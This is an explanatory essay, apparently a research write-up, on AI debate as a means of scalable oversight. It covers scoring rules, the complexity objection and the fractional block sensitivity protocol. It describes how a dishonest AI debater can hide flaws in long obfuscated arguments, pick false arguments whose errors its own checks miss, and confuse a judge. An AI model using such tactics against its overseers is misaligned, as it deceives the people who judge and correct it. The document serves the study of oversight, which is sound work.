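The judge also has to check the earlier steps to know whether the condition holds. If the judge reads the steps in order and stops at the flaw, the honest debater's total advantage averages 2.35 nats, compared with 1.40 nats for unconditional forecasts on all 1,000 steps. Conditioning therefore makes the score fairer, but the judge has to read about 500 steps on average to award it, and by then has already found the flaw.

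Alternatively, the judge could assume that the earlier steps are true and decide the last step on that assumption. In the debate about RSA-2048, the judge would assume that the number has no prime factor below X and ask whether it has one above X. The honest debater would again rely on the primality test and the dishonest debater would again dispute its proof, so the judge would face the original question again.

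### An error spread over ever smaller intervals

Barnes and colleagues describe a counting debate that has the same difficulty, but with quantities instead of true-or-false steps. If the dishonest debater's total is too high by k, its count for each half of the interval is too high by k/2 on average, for each quarter by k/4, and so on.

Debaters who can only estimate a count should give a range of values with probabilities. Suppose both give bell curves with standard deviation s, but the dishonest debater's is centred δ too high. If someone later counted the interval, the honest debater's expected advantage would be δ²/(2s²).

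Suppose k is 8 and the estimate for half of the interval has a standard deviation of 40. The dishonest debater's estimate is 4 too high, so the advantage is 16/3,200, or 0.005 nats. At the next split the error falls to 2. If estimation errors in different parts of the interval are independent, the standard deviation falls only to about 28, and the advantage is 0.0025 nats. Each further round halves the advantage per interval and doubles the number of intervals, so the total stays at 0.01 nats. But a judge who sees only one interval gets a smaller share of that total each round.

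Once the intervals are short enough, both debaters can count exactly, so the honest debater will recognise a wrong count if the debate ends at one. Barnes and colleagues point out that each random choice of a half discards about half of the remaining errors, so with k errors, the honest debater will probably find none if there are many more rounds than log₂ k. With 8 errors, log₂ k is 3, and after ten rounds one debate in 128 ends at a wrong count if the errors fall in separate intervals.

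A logarithmic score would penalise the dishonest debater heavily in that one debate. In the other 127, the dishonest debater would state the same count as an honest one and score equally. Over a long training run, this would create a real incentive to be honest if the judge is reliable. A judge who misjudged 1 per cent of correct counts would impose more undeserved penalties than deserved ones.

### Scoring language models

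All this assumes that models can learn to state accurate probabilities during a debate. Models not trained on such scores have done badly. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models hold 60 policy debates and privately rate their chance of winning after each of three rounds. Since one side wins and the other loses, the two ratings should add up to about 100 per cent. The average rating rose from 72.9 per cent after the opening speeches to 83.3 per cent by the end. In 61.7 per cent of debates, both sides gave themselves a final rating above 75 per cent.

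When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent, their confidence began at 50 per cent but still rose to 57.1. Prasad and Nguyen measured confidence in winning rather than in a particular step, and the models date from early 2025 or before. But a debater whose confidence rises by seven points for no good reason is far from being able to distinguish 99.9 per cent from 99.99.

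In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained for calibration using prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. They trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score on questions about long reading passages, with stronger language models judging the leaf claims. After 100 rounds of training, a one-billion-parameter model showed no consistent improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also fluctuated. In a sample debate, the three-billion version gave probabilities that were all near 50 per cent, even though it had access to the passage.

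Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives do not automatically become something a model can learn, and that the failure is not just a matter of scale. Their experiments only weakly support the second conclusion, because the models were small, the sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the leaf verdicts were noisy. The debates were also too shallow to test obfuscation, as Guan and Hou acknowledge. The results do show that applying a proper scoring rule directly does not guarantee a calibrated model.

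The choice of scoring rule also matters. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correct answers with a score for the model's stated confidence. A more accurate answer always earns a higher expected reward with the Brier score, but a less accurate one can earn more with the logarithmic score. For example, if a correct answer earns one point and the logarithmic score is added to that, an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. A debate that rewarded both correctness and calibration could therefore teach debaters to prefer claims they were sure about, even if those claims were useless.

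The logarithmic rule penalizes misplaced certainty so heavily that it can register rare flaws, but a few mistakes by the judge can then outweigh everything else. The Brier score avoids this problem but barely registers rare flaws. Its expected advantage for the honest debater is (p − q)², which is 0.0000008 in the 1,000-step case, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Where scoring works, and which true answers it costs

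Probability scoring works well when false steps are common. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 steps are false, and the honest debater gives each step a 90 per cent chance of being true while its opponent gives each 99.99 per cent. The honest debater's advantage is then 0.60 nats per step, more than 400 times its advantage with a single flaw. A judge who wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true steps makes only nine such mistakes, compared with 100 real flaws. A ten-step argument with one flaw gives the same advantage per step, and the judge can read all ten steps.

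For long arguments with few flaws, the judge's rate of rejecting correct steps has to be well below the share of steps that are false. A program that checks formal proofs can achieve this, though it can usually check the whole proof as well. A person assessing steps in a physics argument probably can't keep the rate that low.

True answers that depend on many nearly certain steps are hard to confirm with calibration scoring. If the defender gives a step a 99.99 per cent probability of being true and the opponent gives it 99.9 per cent, the judge has to be more than 99.96 per cent confident in that step to side with the defender. If one step among 1,000 is false, the judge has to read 950 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Confirming such an answer therefore takes almost as much work as reading the entire argument.

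Lowering the standard of proof for the conclusion doesn't help much, because being 90 per cent confident that 1,000 steps all hold still requires about 99.99 per cent confidence in each. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer far more often than they can write out an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. Requiring such an argument in a debate rules out many answers that an expert would be right to give.

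## Can the honest debater object that an argument is too complex to check?

Probabilities let an honest debater express doubt about every step, but they don't change what happens when the debater can't say which step is wrong. Under the 2019 rules, an argument counted as correct in that case. If a debate ended with no disputed objection left, Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume that any objection a debater had conceded was probably valid, and that nobody had an obvious objection to the remaining claims.

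They were fairly sure that judges should not reason this way, because a concession may have little to do with the truth. A dishonest debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning gains by raising any objection that is more than 10 per cent likely to succeed. The honest debater should contest the objection only if it is more likely to win that dispute than to win the debate after conceding the point. It may therefore concede a false objection because the point matters little.

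When an argument is obfuscated, the honest debater makes no specific objection because it cannot find the flaw, and the judge takes this as a sign that there is none. The complexity objection is meant to correct that inference by letting the honest debater say that it found no flaw, but that nobody should have expected it to find one. The debaters can then hold a second debate about whether that is true.

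### The obvious next step

The idea came up in the comments on Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post. A reader understood the post to show that experts can generally build obfuscated arguments that don't look suspicious at first. Barnes agreed, but pointed out that the arguments only have to look unsuspicious to the judge. The opposing expert may find them very suspicious, but that doesn't help unless the expert can explain why.

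A reader suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's arguments were too complex to check. Barnes called that the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to justify in a debate. For example, a physicist who has solved many problems may feel that one approach will be messier than another. She thought debate probably worked poorly for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data rather than from reasoning step by step.

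The same question arises when the honest debater defends a long, true argument and wants the judge to believe that an opponent would have found any flaw. Barnes and Christiano list three reasons why the debater might fail to persuade the judge: that claim may be untrue, the debater may not know whether it is true, or the debater may know it is true but be unable to explain why.

### How much a failed search proves

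Both cases depend on one number. Let s be the probability that the opponent would find a flaw if the argument had one, and let p be the judge's initial probability that the argument is sound. Assume that nobody can convince the judge of a flaw in a sound argument. The search then always fails if the argument is sound, and fails with probability 1 − s if it is flawed. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the judge's belief in the argument after a failed search should be

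p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s)).

Starting from even odds, this simplifies to 1/(2 − s).

| Chance of finding an existing flaw (s) | Belief in the argument after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.01 | 50.25% |

The old default, that an argument is probably sound if the opponent finds nothing, is reasonable at the top of the table, but at the bottom the search gives the judge almost no information. In the argument with 1,000 steps and one random check, s is 0.001.

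Repeating the debate helps if the searches are independent. If each search has a 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw when there is one, 230 searches have a 90 per cent chance, so if they all fail, the judge's belief that the argument is sound should rise to 91 per cent. But if the debater cannot recognise the mistake even when looking at the right step, 230 copies of that debater will miss it too.

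A judge who doesn't know s has to average over the possibilities. If 0.9 and 0.01 seem equally likely, the average is 0.455, and a failed search raises the judge's belief only to 65 per cent. The second debate matters so much because the judge still needs to know which row of the table applies after the search fails.

A model's general record at finding mistakes can be a poor guide to s, because a dishonest debater chooses which argument to present. Suppose the model catches 90 per cent of ordinary errors. The dishonest debater, a copy of the same model, could draft many false arguments, search each for flaws and submit one in which it found none. For that argument, s may be close to zero rather than 0.9.

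If both sides present arguments, the judge can compare them. Suppose exactly one argument is flawed, each is equally likely to be the flawed one, and neither debater has found a flaw in the other's. Let s₁ be the chance of finding a flaw in the honest argument if it had one, and s₂ the same chance for the dishonest argument. The odds in favour of the honest argument are then (1 − s₂) to (1 − s₁). If the two chances are equal, the odds stay even. The honest debater therefore needs to show that a flaw in its own argument would be easier to find than a flaw in its opponent's.

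### Why the objection works for RSA-2048

In the debate over whether RSA-2048 has prime factors, the honest debater can show that it can't reliably find the flaw in the dishonest argument, because doing so would mean factoring the number. Everyone therefore expects it to fail, so its failure is no evidence for the dishonest side, and s₂ is close to zero.

The honest argument uses a primality test, which is much easier to check. Barnes and Christiano don't specify a test, but a simple one uses Fermat's little theorem. If N is prime and a is a whole number that N does not divide, then dividing a^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 15 and a = 2, a^(N−1) is 2^14 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime. The calculation doesn't use the factors 3 and 5. For a number the size of RSA-2048, a computer needs only a few thousand multiplications if it keeps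 only the remainder after each one.

The theorem also has a short proof. If N is prime, multiplying each number from 1 to N − 1 by a and taking the remainders after dividing by N gives the same numbers in a different order. For N = 7 and a = 3, the remainders are 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4. The product of the original numbers therefore has the same remainder as the product of the multiplied numbers, which is the original product times a^(N−1). Because N is prime, one can cancel the original product, which leaves a^(N−1) with a remainder of 1.

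A debater's claim that this proof contains a mistake too well hidden to find is not very believable. If the judge puts s₁ at 0.99 and s₂ at 0.01, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the honest argument. Barnes told Filan it would be fairly obvious in this case that finding a mistake in the proof was much easier than finding the factors. She and Christiano thought it should be possible to identify and ban dishonest arguments of this kind.

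Another reader of their post asked why the judge couldn't verify every step of the honest argument. The judge could, because the proof is so short. That makes the example an easy case for the complexity objection, since the honest argument would hardly need a debate without the dishonest one.

The same reasoning applies whenever a short argument proves that something exists without finding it. For example, any rule that turns 300-digit numbers into 100-digit numbers must give some pair of inputs the same output, because there are more inputs than outputs. This proof is easy to check, but for some rules finding such a pair is extremely hard. In the write-up of their 2019 work, Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about whether any string of ones and zeros has a certain property. The honest debater can prove that such a string exists but doesn't know which one it is. The dishonest debater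 denies this and splits the possibilities into cases, and the honest debater has to guess which case contains the string.

Longer proofs are less reliable. Barnes and Christiano point out that people have believed incorrect proofs for years, so competent readers who find no error in a proof can have weaker evidence that it is correct than they think.

### Why it fails in physics

With RSA-2048, the judge can estimate s from the problem itself, because factoring a number that large is hard for everyone. A flaw in a physics argument may be easy for one physicist to find and impossible for another, so s depends on the debater. When Barnes could not find the mistake in the argument from Bernoulli's principle, the argument may have been hard to check, or she may just not have known enough physics. The judge, who knows even less physics, can't tell which.

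The honest debater's probabilities don't help. A reader of the 2020 post noticed that, in the argument tree about a ball on a string, the honest debater had doubted every component equally, as would someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

Barnes told Filan that if she were judging a debate about mechanics, she might find an argument suspicious because she senses that arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces. In a debate about quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. An expert could tell her that an approach was unusually roundabout, but a dishonest expert could say the same about the honest approach. Both would be appealing to experience that she lacks and they can't break down into steps.

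Researchers could replace some of this intuition with a measurement by giving experts a set of false arguments, along with true ones for comparison, and counting how often they found the flaw. Barnes said she would be excited to see people run such experiments, but warned that models might be capable of a strategy that humans are not naturally good at. Experts might therefore find flaws less often in arguments written by an AI system than in those written by human debaters. The test arguments would also have to come from writers trying hard to hide their mistakes, as a dishonest debater would.

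### Whether a second debate can settle the question

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay about why debate might work, states the assumption that a second debate needs. The essay defines a "defeater" as an explanation of why a proposal or argument is bad, and assumes that every bad argument, including every bad defeater, has one. It supports this only by asking what it would mean for an argument to be bad if nobody could ever explain why.

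The complexity objection is a kind of defeater, since it gives a reason to disregard an argument without saying where the flaw is. A dishonest debater can reply that any flaw would have been easy to find. If that reply is false, there should be an explanation of why, as there is for RSA-2048. In physics an explanation may also exist, but the honest debater may not be able to produce it. Assuming that an explanation exists is therefore not enough for a debate, because the debater must also be able to find it and the judge must be able to follow it.

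The essay's author acknowledges part of this problem, conceding that the judge cannot tell honest play from dishonest play if a dishonest player can always find another convincing reply. The author would prefer to assume that such replies exist but are harder to find during training.

The essay's scoring system also makes an uncertain objection risky. A debater gains one point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous one, and loses two if the next reply seems to defeat theirs. By the essay's estimate, an honest debater should object only if they are at least twice as likely to refute the opponent as to be dishonestly refuted in return. A physicist who expects the judge to find both sides equally persuasive would do better to concede, even if the opponent's argument is impossible to check.

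The second debate can also become obfuscated. The dishonest debater might argue at length that flaws in its first argument would be easy to find, and the honest debater might know this is wrong but be unable to say where. The honest debater could raise the complexity objection again, but that would lead to a third debate with the same problem. The series ends only when someone has an argument about s that the judge can follow. For RSA-2048, the argument is simply that reliably finding the flaw would mean factoring the number.

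Researchers have reached little agreement on how serious the problem is in practice. Shah (2021), in *[AN #132]: Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, was unsure whether it would arise and thought researchers should be able to address it with whatever techniques they use for robustness (reliable behaviour on difficult or hostile inputs). He also said he was very confused about how the problem and robustness were related and wanted to see more work. Barnes replied that she would like more detail.

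One application would be to train debaters to find the flaws in obfuscated arguments. This would raise s, which is more useful than arguing about its value, and researchers could measure the improvement on arguments with known errors. It might work for physics, where a better physicist would sometimes see the mistake, but it would not work where finding the flaw requires solving a problem like factoring. The same training may also make the opponent better at hiding errors.

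### Three versions of the rule

Developers could write the complexity objection into the rules in different ways, and the choice determines which true answers a debater can still establish.

In the simplest version, the objector wins outright. The rules limit an argument's complexity, such as its number of steps, and a debater who exceeds the limit loses as soon as the opponent points this out. In a similar suggestion, Barnes told Filan that monitors could watch for anything suspicious in a debate and developers could ban certain types of argument. A fixed limit stops obfuscated arguments that need more steps than it allows, but it also excludes every true answer whose only argument is over the limit, even if any flaw in that argument would be easy to find. In the prime-counting debate over a range of 10^30 numbers, debaters who could count exactly would spot a false subtotal at once, so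 s would be nearly 1. The rule would still exclude the argument for its size, although debate was invented to handle arguments like this. Li and colleagues later gave a provable form of the outright win, based on how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors instead of on the argument's length.

A milder version shifts the burden of proof to the debater who made the argument, who must then support the conclusion in a way the judge can check. The objection doesn't decide the debate, but the opponent's failure to refute the argument no longer counts in its favour. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* has the judge evaluate every claim on its merits, whereas in the usual theory the judge accepts claims about large computations until someone disproves them. According to the essay, this naturally gives debate the power of NP, and the case for reaching PSPACE is uncertain.

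A reader of the 2020 post proposed a practical way to meet this burden. Each debater would first write out a full argument in language the judge understands, and the opponent could then quote any passage that was unsupported or contradicted another passage. Barnes said that this was close to how she imagined running debates in practice, but that it works only if the argument is short enough to write down. With debaters limited to polynomial time, this method can solve only problems in the complexity class MA.

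A true answer has a better chance if the objection shifts the burden than if it causes an outright loss, because the proposer can try again. A physicist who began with a long calculation about forces could replace it with a short argument from the conservation of energy. A true answer still loses if no argument for it is short enough to write out. This would include the total in the prime-counting debate if the only way to support it is to count.

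The third version opens a separate debate about s, as the reader of the 2020 post suggested. If the judge concludes that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one, the original argument stands, however long it is. The proposer could defend the prime-counting answer this way by asking the judge to give the opponent false counts for other ranges, and showing that the opponent finds the errors every time.

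A separate debate excludes two groups of true answers. In the first group, s really is low because the argument is long and depends on every step, so nobody could be expected to find a single mistake. If the judge starts from even odds and wants to be 90 per cent sure of the argument, s has to be at least 0.89. With 1,000 steps, one possible flaw and no clue where to look, an opponent would have to check 889 steps to reach that figure. In the second group, s is high but the proposer can't convince the judge of it. An experienced physicist may be right that any mistake in a certain kind of calculation soon becomes obvious, but have no argument for this except having done many such calculations.

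The rules also need a default for second debates that the judge can't decide. If the default is to accept the original argument, a dishonest debater can get an obfuscated physics argument accepted by making the question of s too confusing to decide. If the default is to reject it, an honest physicist loses whenever the judge can't follow the reasons for trusting the calculation, so a dishonest opponent has a strong incentive to confuse the judge.

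## Can a debater lose for making a conclusion depend on every step?

A limit on an argument's length excludes long arguments whose conclusions would survive several errors, along with fragile ones that a single error would overturn. Li and colleagues limit fragility instead. Alice, who defends the claim, loses if her opponent Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her sub-claims. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

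Bob never has to say where the flaw is. He also doesn't have to persuade the judge that a flaw would be hard to find, which the complexity objection failed to do in physics.

### How the protocol works

Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent that has carried out a research project in quantitative social science. Alice defends the agent's claim that a statistical assumption is justified. Each of her sub-claims is that one published paper is correct and supports the assumption.

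Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregation rule, which turns the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the main claim. If the answers to the sub-claims are correct, the rule must return the correct answer to the main claim. It might require every sub-claim to be true, or only a majority. The rule may also reject a way of dividing a claim into sub-claims if people can't easily verify that the division is valid, and a debater who proposes such a division loses.

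Each round then has the same steps:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into q sub-claims and gives a yes-or-no answer to each. She loses if the aggregation rule, applied to these answers, contradicts her answer to the current claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. She loses if the result is above a limit ρ (rho) that the developers have set in advance.
3. If she is within the limit, Bob draws one sub-claim at random. That sub-claim, with Alice's answer to it, becomes the subject of the next round.

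After d rounds the judge answers the remaining question directly, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

In the 2019 rules, a debater could attack the inference from the sub-claims to the conclusion. Here the aggregation rule fixes that inference in advance, so people must be able to see that a breakdown is valid before they know which sub-claims are true. In the example, they would have to know that Alice has listed all the relevant papers, because she could leave out the ones that disagree with her. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify that a breakdown is valid. The sub-claims in Guan and Hou's experiments were often irrelevant, which suggests that this assumption may be hard to meet in ordinary language.

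### Fractional block sensitivity

The measure of sensitivity comes from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask about its input. Call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those sub-claims would reverse the conclusion. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B. The fractional block sensitivity is the solution of this problem:

- maximise the sum of all the weights w_B,
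- with every w_B at least 0,
- and with the weights of the blocks that contain any one sub-claim adding up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum subject to constraints that are also sums. Every linear program has a dual, a second program that has the same optimal value. Here the dual gives weights t_i to the individual sub-claims instead of to the blocks:

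- minimise the sum of all the weights t_i,
- with every t_i at least 0,
- and with the weights inside every sensitive block adding up to at least 1.

The two programs describe a game in which Alice hides a set of errors that makes her conclusion false, and Bob tries to find one by looking at a single sub-claim. If the sensitivity is 4, Alice can choose among sensitive blocks at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights w_B, so that no sub-claim is false more than a quarter of the time. Bob can choose a sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights t_i, so that he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error whichever block Alice chose. Neither player can improve on this because the two programs have the same value.

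Suppose a conclusion requires A and at least one of B and C, and Alice says that all three are true. The conclusion fails if A is false, or if B and C are both false. Bob can give A a weight of 1 and B and C a weight of 1/2 each, for a total of 2. If he picks one sub-claim to check in proportion to these weights, he checks A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. He then has at least an even chance of checking a false sub-claim, whichever way the conclusion fails.

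The sensitivity depends on both the rule and Alice's answers. If a conclusion requires 99 steps and she says all of them are true, each step is a sensitive block on its own and the sensitivity is 99. If she says the conclusion fails because step 12 is false and the rest are true, only step 12 matters and the sensitivity is 1. A debater who can point to the flaw in a long chain therefore stays within the limit.

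### Ninety-nine papers

Suppose the agreed rule is a majority of 99 papers, so the claim needs support from at least 50. Alice says that 66 support it. Her conclusion is false only if at least 17 of those 66 don't, which would leave her with 49 or fewer. Errors about the other 33 papers could only help her. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, so that any 17 of them add up to 1, and gives the rest no weight. The weights total 66/17, or about 3.9. He then draws one of the 66 papers uniformly at random. If Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of drawing a paper she has misdescribed.

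If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one error would overturn it. Each of the 50 papers then needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 50. In general, if k ≥ 50 papers support the claim, the sensitivity is k/(k − 49).

The last column of the table is for a five-round debate in which the claim in every round is a vote of the same kind.

| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Lowest chance of catching a false claim in five rounds |
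|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, 99 in favour | 50 | 1.98 | 1 in 30 |
| Majority rule, 66 in favour | 17 | 3.9 | 1 in 882 |
| Majority rule, 60 in favour | 11 | 5.5 | 1 in 4,828 |
| Majority rule, 55 in favour | 6 | 9.2 | 1 in 64,723 |
| Majority rule, 50 in favour | 1 | 50 | 1 in 312.5 million |
| All 99 must be true | 1 | 99 | 1 in 9.5 billion |

With a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers. If she has 60, she loses even though the claim is true by the agreed standard, with a margin of 21 papers. A limit of 10 would let her win with 55 but make false claims much harder to catch.

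The judge hardly needs a debate to check a single majority vote. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), which relies on a related robustness assumption, acknowledges that the checker in its majority-vote experiments could have estimated the result by sampling, without any help. Alice's list saves some reading, because one false entry is enough to defeat her. If the majority she claims is false, checking ten papers drawn from her 66 gives the judge about a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. Without the list, the judge would have to read about half of the 99 papers to distinguish 66 supporters from 49 as reliably. The protocol is more useful when nobody can judge a paper directly and each one has to be broken down in turn.

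### Why Bob catches a false claim

Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's answer to the original question is wrong, she loses a d-round debate with probability at least ρ^(−d), whatever she does. They prove this by following one false answer down the tree.

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false. Her answers to the sub-claims must lead to that false answer under the aggregation rule, or she loses at once. Correct answers would lead to the correct conclusion, so at least one of hers is wrong. Correcting all the wrong ones would reverse the conclusion, so the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block. Bob's weights inside that block add up to at least 1, and his weights overall add up to at most ρ. He therefore draws a wrongly answered sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ, and the next round again starts from a false answer. If this happens d times in a row, the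 judge sees a false answer at the leaf and Alice loses.

For ρ = 4 and d = 5, Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer in a single debate. If every claim has 99 sub-claims, the tree has 99^5 leaves, about 9.5 billion. Running the debate about 3,070 times gives Bob a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once.

The judge learns almost nothing from a single debate. The chance of finding an existing flaw, called s in the complexity objection, is about 0.001 in the worst case, so a judge who starts from even odds should be only 50.02 per cent confident after Alice survives one debate. Repeating the debate does give the judge independent evidence, because Bob makes a fresh random draw each time and doesn't rely on recognising anything, whereas two copies of a debater may overlook the same mistake.

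His calculation can still take a lot of computation, because the dual has a constraint for every sensitive block and 99 sub-claims have about 6 × 10^29 subsets. For a vote, symmetry gives the solution in one line. The dual for a complicated rule with many sub-claims might be too hard to solve, which is a reason to choose simple rules.

### What honest Alice needs

The completeness theorem says that an honest Alice wins every debate, whatever Bob does, if there is an argument tree for her answer that meets three conditions:

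- She can work out the sub-claims of every claim in the tree.
- She can answer every claim in the tree correctly.
- At every branching, given the correct answers, the sensitivity is at most ρ.

If she takes time T_D to find the sub-claims of one claim and time T to answer each sub-claim, a debate with d rounds and q sub-claims per claim takes her on the order of d(T_D + qT). With five rounds and 99 sub-claims per claim, she answers 495 sub-claims per debate instead of billions.

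She needs only one such tree, so a fragile argument for the same answer doesn't hurt her if she has a sturdy one to present. But she must know the answer to every sub-claim, including those Bob will probably never draw. A physicist who trusts a conclusion from experience but is unsure about several steps in its written justification doesn't meet this condition.

### Why better rules alone won't help

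Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any fixed argument tree in which every branching has a sensitivity of at least ρ. They combine the judge and an honest Bob into one checker, which may read the whole tree, exchange any number of messages with Alice and ask for m human judgments. For any such checker, some alternative set of human judgments would reverse the conclusion but change the checker's chance of accepting it by at most mρ^(−d).

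A checker whose error rate is at most ε for either answer therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgments. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and an error rate of 5 per cent, that is 922. The protocol uses a few thousand debates, each with one judgment, so its total is of the same order.

The proof uses the first linear program, which guarantees a set of leaves that the checker is unlikely to ask about but whose answers, if changed together, reverse the conclusion. If only those answers change, the checker receives the same answers as before unless it asks about one of those leaves. When claims are nested, the sensitivities of the levels multiply, which gives ρ^d.

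In 2020 Barnes and Christiano suspected that obfuscated arguments might be "an important quantitative limitation" for debate. In this model, ρ^d is that quantity.

The bound has two stated assumptions. The first is that all the leaf questions are different, because 99 copies of one question need only one answer. The second is that human judgment is a black box, meaning the only way to learn a person's answer is to ask. Classical results on interactive proofs go further by using the checker's own program, which a mathematician can rewrite in a more convenient form. Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment in this way, but they leave open whether a weaker departure from the black-box assumption would help.

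The black-box assumption also prevents Bob from predicting human judgments himself. A real Bob is usually a copy of the same model as Alice, so if she can predict what people would say about every leaf, he may be able to as well. In the theorem, he has to ask for every judgment he uses, and each one counts towards m. Li and colleagues list as an open question whether Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice could break the barrier, but that ability can't help with a truly obfuscated argument.

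The theorem is also about a fixed tree, so it does not show that a conclusion is hard to establish just because one argument for it is fragile. To conclude that no protocol can settle a question with less work, one has to rule out a more robust argument for the answer.

### Comparison with prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate handles the same class of problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a breakdown ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-claim, taken separately, is wrong with probability at most ε. They show that this is equivalent to having fractional block sensitivity of at most ρ. An earlier version of their main theorem contained an error because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun, who also worked on the sensitivity protocol, found and corrected it. The two protocols differ in what Bob does and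 in what the proofs guarantee.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Estimate the probabilities of the sub-claims | Check the sensitivity and draw a sub-claim |
| Who chooses the next sub-claim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| Guarantee against false answers | On average over a set of questions | On every question |
| Bob's winning strategy | Depends on Alice's strategy | The same against every Alice |
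| Equilibrium | Stackelberg | Dominant strategy |

An average-case guarantee limits how much reward Alice can earn by lying across the whole range of training questions, but she can still get away with lying on a few. The sensitivity protocol gives a worst-case guarantee, meaning that a false answer to any question has at least the stated chance of being caught. This newer protocol does not need an average-case analysis, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had written that they believed was necessary for the same class of problems.

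In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best response to it. Prover-estimator debate needs Alice to commit first because Bob must find probabilities that this particular Alice can't distinguish from the truth. The proof constructs these probabilities by adjusting Bob's estimates wherever Alice can still tell the difference. Each adjustment requires the true answers, so nobody could run this construction, and the proof shows only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists. The bound on his size grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims, so the method suits claims with few sub-claims at each step, but not a vote among 99 papers.

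A player can follow a dominant strategy regardless of what the other player does, which should make training simpler. In prover-estimator debate, developers should update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he keeps up with her current strategy. In the sensitivity protocol, a short program could play the honest Bob, since he only solves the dual and draws at random. Guan and Hou's failure to train a calibrated estimator would not matter here, because this Bob doesn't estimate anything. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent for computations that are robust in a similar sense.

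The factor of ρ^d remains in both protocols. In prover-estimator debate, the difference in reward between an honest and a dishonest Alice is on the order of ρ^(−d), so developers need roughly ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal.

### Proofs, long chains and close votes

An argument that needs every step does badly however Alice presents it. Suppose she has a proof of 1,024 steps. If she lists them all at once, the sensitivity is 1,024 and she loses immediately under a limit of 4. She can instead divide the proof into four parts, each part into four smaller ones, and so on for five rounds. Each branching then has a sensitivity of 4, so she passes every check.

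But the proof is still fragile, even though it now meets the limit. If one step is false, each debate finds it with probability 1 in 1,024, which is no better than checking a random step. The 3,070 debates needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding it would take the judge more work than reading all 1,024 steps once. Since sensitivities multiply, no other grouping helps. The developers can reject such proofs by setting a low limit and few rounds, or accept them and check almost everything.

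The physics arguments from the 2020 experiments were also largely chains of necessary steps. An argument with 60 such steps fits into three rounds of four parts each, but the judge would again do better to read it all. The judge cannot read the whole argument for a count of the primes in a range of 10^30 numbers. Each split into halves has a sensitivity of only 2, but after 100 splits the guaranteed chance of catching a false total is about 1 in 10^30. The measure does not reflect how easily the debaters could spot a false subtotal, because it depends only on how the conclusion follows from the sub-claims.

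Alice loses on close questions whichever answer she gives. If the papers divide 50 to 49, the sensitivity is 50 whether she says that a majority supports the claim or that it doesn't, so she loses under a limit of 4. A loss therefore means that Alice failed to establish her answer, and the judge can't infer that the opposite is true.

Even the social science project contains chains of this kind. A majority of papers may support the statistical assumption, but the final result also requires the right data, correct code and defensible decisions about which cases to exclude. If the result needs ten such parts, that level has a sensitivity of 10 before anyone breaks down the parts themselves.

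### Do fragile arguments deserve suspicion?

Li and colleagues defend these losses as a natural restriction. They say one should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at every step and would collapse if a single piece of evidence changed.

A calculation supports them where judgments are fuzzy. Suppose people misjudge each of the 99 papers 10 per cent of the time, independently. If 66 papers support the claim, the misjudgments overturn the majority less than once in 10,000 times. If only 50 do, the misjudgments overturn it about 45 per cent of the time. If the conclusion requires all 99 to be true and they are, the chance that people will judge all of them correctly is about 1 in 34,000. Refusing to certify the last two arguments loses very little, because the judgments behind them would not have justified much confidence.

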